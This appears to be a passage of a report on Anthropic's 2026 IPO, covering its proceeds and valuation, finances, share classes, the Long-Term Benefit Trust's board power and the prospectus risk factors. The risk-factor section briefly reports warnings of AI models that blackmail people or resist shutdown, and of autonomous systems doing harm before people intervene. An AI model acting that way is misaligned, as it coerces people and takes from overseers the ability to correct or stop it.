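The final total was 53 percent higher than the midpoint of the proposal. Most of the increase came from selling 37 percent more shares, and the rest came from a 12 percent higher price.

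Anthropic's IPO set the record whether or not the underwriters' options are counted. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* compares the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, and both figures exclude the options. The $85 billion often given for SpaceX presumably includes its option, in which case the comparable figure for Anthropic is $93.5 billion.

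The private sale was at the same price. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which make chips or rent out computing power. Their $26 billion brought the total Anthropic received to $117.6 billion before fees.

According to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), the shares opened at $111.50, 34 percent above the IPO price, and closed at just over $97, 17 percent above it. Someone who bought at the opening price had lost 13 percent by the close.

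Reports of the company's value that day are hard to reconcile. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the opening price briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. Bhuiyan (2026) reports in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* that it was worth $1.3 trillion at the close, more than a third less, although the shares had fallen by only 13 percent.

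A rough share count supports the higher figure. The prospectus lists a block of 846.8 million shares as about 5 percent of the company, so there were about 17 billion shares before the sale. The public and private sales added 1.4 billion, which puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion at $83 a share, $1.8 trillion at $97 and just over $2 trillion at $111.50. Reuters had also expected a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in a story KSL carried as *Who controls powerful AI?*. The $1.3 trillion figure probably leaves out some shares, perhaps those without votes.

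### What the accounts showed

The filings were the public's first full look at Anthropic's finances. Revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Quarterly growth slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic's models had a weak third quarter compared with OpenAI's, and expects growth to pick up again.

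Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It blamed the loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power reserved years ahead, and on a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter.

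Some headlines gave a far larger loss. *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report in The Register that Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of the year, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that lenders could exchange for shares. As the shares rose in value, the notes did too, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though Anthropic paid nothing.

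By 2 November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, including $121.3 billion for Google's cloud. Rijo writes that the spending is spread over about two decades. The total equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic can meet its commitments comfortably only if it keeps growing.

### Who controls the company

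Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate owning the company from controlling it. The public can buy only Class A.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
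| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few specified matters | No |

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote, so they would win even if every public shareholder voted against them. They keep that percentage if the company issues more shares, and even if they give away most of their own. Anthropic warned in the S-1 that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

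Special voting shares for founders are common in technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, such companies have on average done better for shareholders in their first three years than technology companies with a single class, which may help explain why investors accept so little power.

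The founders' control has two limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its vote follows that of the Class A shares, so the other shareholders could decide the matter. The Class F share also disappears if the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Reuters reports that the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms, so new shareholders could replace only some of the directors each year.

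The listing moved power from investors to founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported on 7 October that preferred shareholders, who were mostly outside investors, elected one director and ordinary shareholders elected two. The founders' vote now normally decides all three seats.

### How secure the Trust's majority is

The Trust elects the other four directors, who form a one-seat majority of the board. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it created the Trust to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly.

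In late October, one of the Trust's four seats on the board was empty. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, who had worked in the first Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, to the other three. The remaining directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela and the investor Yasmin Razavi. According to loops, the charter in force that month let the chief executive break a tie. The Trust could have gained its majority by filling the empty seat.

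Even with the seat filled, the Trust does not fully control all four. 凤凰网, summarising a TechCrunch report, says one belongs to a "designated" director. If the Trust chooses that director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires such a committee to be independent, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, so Amodei can serve on the committee and help challenge the Trust's choices.

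Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This matters most if the Trust tries to replace directors to stop the founders from doing something dangerous. The Trust can be sure of only three seats, the same number as the founders, and the employees might decide who gets the seventh.

Nobody knows which side Anthropic's employees would take. Many want AI development to slow down, as the replies to Coxon showed, but they also own shares that would probably lose value in a pause. The nearest precedent favours the executives. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, and he was back within days after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that an independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a disagreement about safety. In a similar dispute, Anthropic's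 employees would have a formal vote, which is more orderly than threatening to resign.

The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy either, according to the account of the S-1 in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They advise and choose directors, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide how to train and release Claude. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque and reports that it can stop company decisions. If the trustees have no authority over strategy, any such power must be limited to particular matters.

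It is also unclear who at Anthropic makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit rule that leaves this to the board. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has written authority to halt a release.

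Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and its membership supports that view. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, and Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was empty. The members are experienced and may be good at resisting pressure, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety, unlike Christiano at OpenAI.

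### How the structure can change

The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, so shareholders cannot vote them out. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the founders helped select the first trustees.

Abolishing the Trust's powers is harder than replacing a director. According to loops, the charter in force in early October required the Trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders to convert the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares. That charter gave shareholders no way to override the Trust. The agreement that governs the Trust was not public at the time, but loops presumed that it let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. When Anthropic introduced the Trust as an experiment in 2023, it said that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders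 could change the Trust without the trustees' agreement.

The founders' new share makes it harder to form such a majority against their wishes. Anyone who wanted to weaken the Trust by a general shareholder vote would need the founders' support. The structure protects the Trust much better from investors than from the founders.

The directors' legal duty to the public would outlast both. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Reuters reports that the directors would remain bound by that provision even if someone with no commitment to the mission acquired the Trust's stock.

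The listing also made it much easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit and purpose. They now need to hold $2 million of shares, which was about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. A charity or a group of worried employees could afford that, though their case would still be hard to win.

### What Anthropic told investors about the dangers

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in the October prospectus, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing.

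Most of the risk-factor pages in Anthropic's S-1 cover ordinary business risks, such as losing key staff or breaking regulations. But *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to The Register, the warnings include models that blackmail people or resist being shut down.

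Two of the risk factors Ortutay describes are close to what Coxon feared. One is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. The other is that increasingly autonomous systems could do large-scale harm before any person intervenes. Anthropic added that a serious accident with another company's AI could also hurt its own business.

According to Rijo, the warning that Anthropic might soon meet its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration first appeared in the 2 November amendment. The study METR had finished four days earlier may well have prompted the change, though Anthropic's own estimates had been close to the threshold since the summer.

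Lawyers write risk factors mainly to protect a company from buyers who later lose money, so a long list of dangers doesn't prove that the company is being candid. The warnings still matter, because buyers can sue over a misleading prospectus but not over most remarks that executives make about extinction. Coxon had complained that executives voice their fears only in private, but on 26 October Anthropic publicly disclosed the possibility of extinction to investors.

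Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary technical problem. He thought Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal company. The prospectus disclosed that a catastrophe was possible, but gave little indication of how likely Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, thought it was.

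The S-1 was consistent with the promises in Amodei's September essay. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would host embedded evaluators but that slowing down would work only if the whole industry did it, so investors had no reason to expect Anthropic to slow down alone.

### The case against listing during a call to slow down

Critics such as Karpf had already objected that Amodei was preparing to sell shares while asking the industry to slow down. The filings made this objection more precise by showing what Anthropic was raising money for.

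Anthropic had committed to buying an enormous amount of computing power, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as presenting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. In his summary, Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors if it fails to achieve this. A month later, Amodei proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could do much of the research while people still controlled its pace, and Amodei wanted the limit to apply to everyone. But investors bought shares in a company that intended to get as close to that limit as its competitors did.

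In a letter to prospective shareholders, Anthropic's founders wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started the company largely to help the world obtain the benefits and avoid the dangers. Ortutay notes that Anthropic presented the listing as a step towards reducing the risks. This follows from Amodei's theory that a leading company can raise safety standards by example, since staying in the lead requires capital for computing power.

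Anthropic clearly needs a great deal of capital in the long run, but it is less clear whether it needed this much in November. Mowshowitz calculates that the company had raised $141 billion in its history and still held $131 billion, which the listing and private sale increased to almost $250 billion. That would cover about three and a half years of operating costs at the third-quarter rate with no revenue, although those costs are rising fast. Anthropic could probably have waited some months, as OpenAI did, but it would have risked selling into a worse market.

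The same money could cover the cost of delaying a model, because Anthropic no longer needs a few rich backers to agree to the delay. But Anthropic would have to keep much of the money in reserve, and its $895.4 billion in commitments suggest that it will spend most of it.

Anthropic's other reply is that its structure protects the mission from shareholders. In the S-1, it called the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The documents largely support the claim about its structure. Shareholders cannot replace the board, force a vote against the founders' wishes or block a pause. They can sell their shares, complain and sue, but the directors' legal duty gives them a good defence for putting safety first. Anthropic therefore can't plausibly blame shareholder votes if it refuses to slow down.

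The structure does little about other pressures. Anthropic must pay for the computing power it has contracted for whether or not it has a new model to sell, so a long slowdown could leave it with large bills and too little revenue. The seven partners in the private sale have no votes, but several sell Anthropic its chips and cloud services and would lose business if it needed less.

Each founder also owns about 240 million shares, worth about $23 billion at the first day's close. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so they would personally lose less if the price fell, but their donations would also shrink. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the employees who might one day vote on a dispute with the Trust could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day.

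Anthropic can still slow down, but the decision now depends on whether seven founders are willing to accept a visible loss. The Trust could pressure them but might not be able to overrule them. Anthropic could have bound itself more firmly. For example, its charter could have required the safety and risk committee to approve each major model, or required the consent of directors chosen by the Trust before the company crossed the threshold for automated AI R&D. Buyers at $83 had accepted having almost no power, so it is hard to believe they would have refused such a clause.

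### How investors treated the safety controversy

Anthropic's shares did not trade on any exchange in September, so no share price shows how investors reacted to Coxon's posts. By the time investors could buy shares, they had two months of public argument, the warnings in the prospectus and METR's report to consider. They bought more shares than Anthropic had first offered, at a higher price than it had first asked. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares for small investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. In June, OpenAI's advisers had worried that small investors might have little interest in buying shares in an AI company.

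The sale also went well even though American share indexes were at a seven-month low on Anthropic's first day of trading. A weak market normally reduces demand, so general enthusiasm for shares does not explain the strong result. The 17 percent gain somewhat overstates demand, because banks usually price an IPO low enough for the shares to rise at first.

However, Nolan had reported in early September that Anthropic's valuation was expected to be close to $2 trillion, and the company sold its shares at a valuation of only about $1.5 trillion. Fear of AI, or of the regulation it might bring, could account for some of the difference. But AI stocks had fallen in the meantime, Anthropic's growth had slowed, and valuations reported before an IPO are often too high. When the third-quarter revenue came out in late October, prediction markets on Anthropic's valuation fell by about 4 percent, according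 to Mowshowitz. This is more direct evidence of what influenced investors than anything known about their response to the safety warnings.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) suggests that investors have unusual difficulty weighing the promise of Anthropic's technology against its dangers. They have little reason to weigh the worst danger, extinction, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone gains nothing by holding cash or another company's shares instead. Anthropic's share price therefore need not reflect the risk of extinction, even if every buyer believes in it. Investors have more reason to consider smaller accidents, lawsuits and a compulsory slowdown, which would hurt Anthropic's owners but leave other investments intact. The demand at $83 suggests that buyers thought these unlikely or affordable, but it is not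 evidence of whether Coxon was right.
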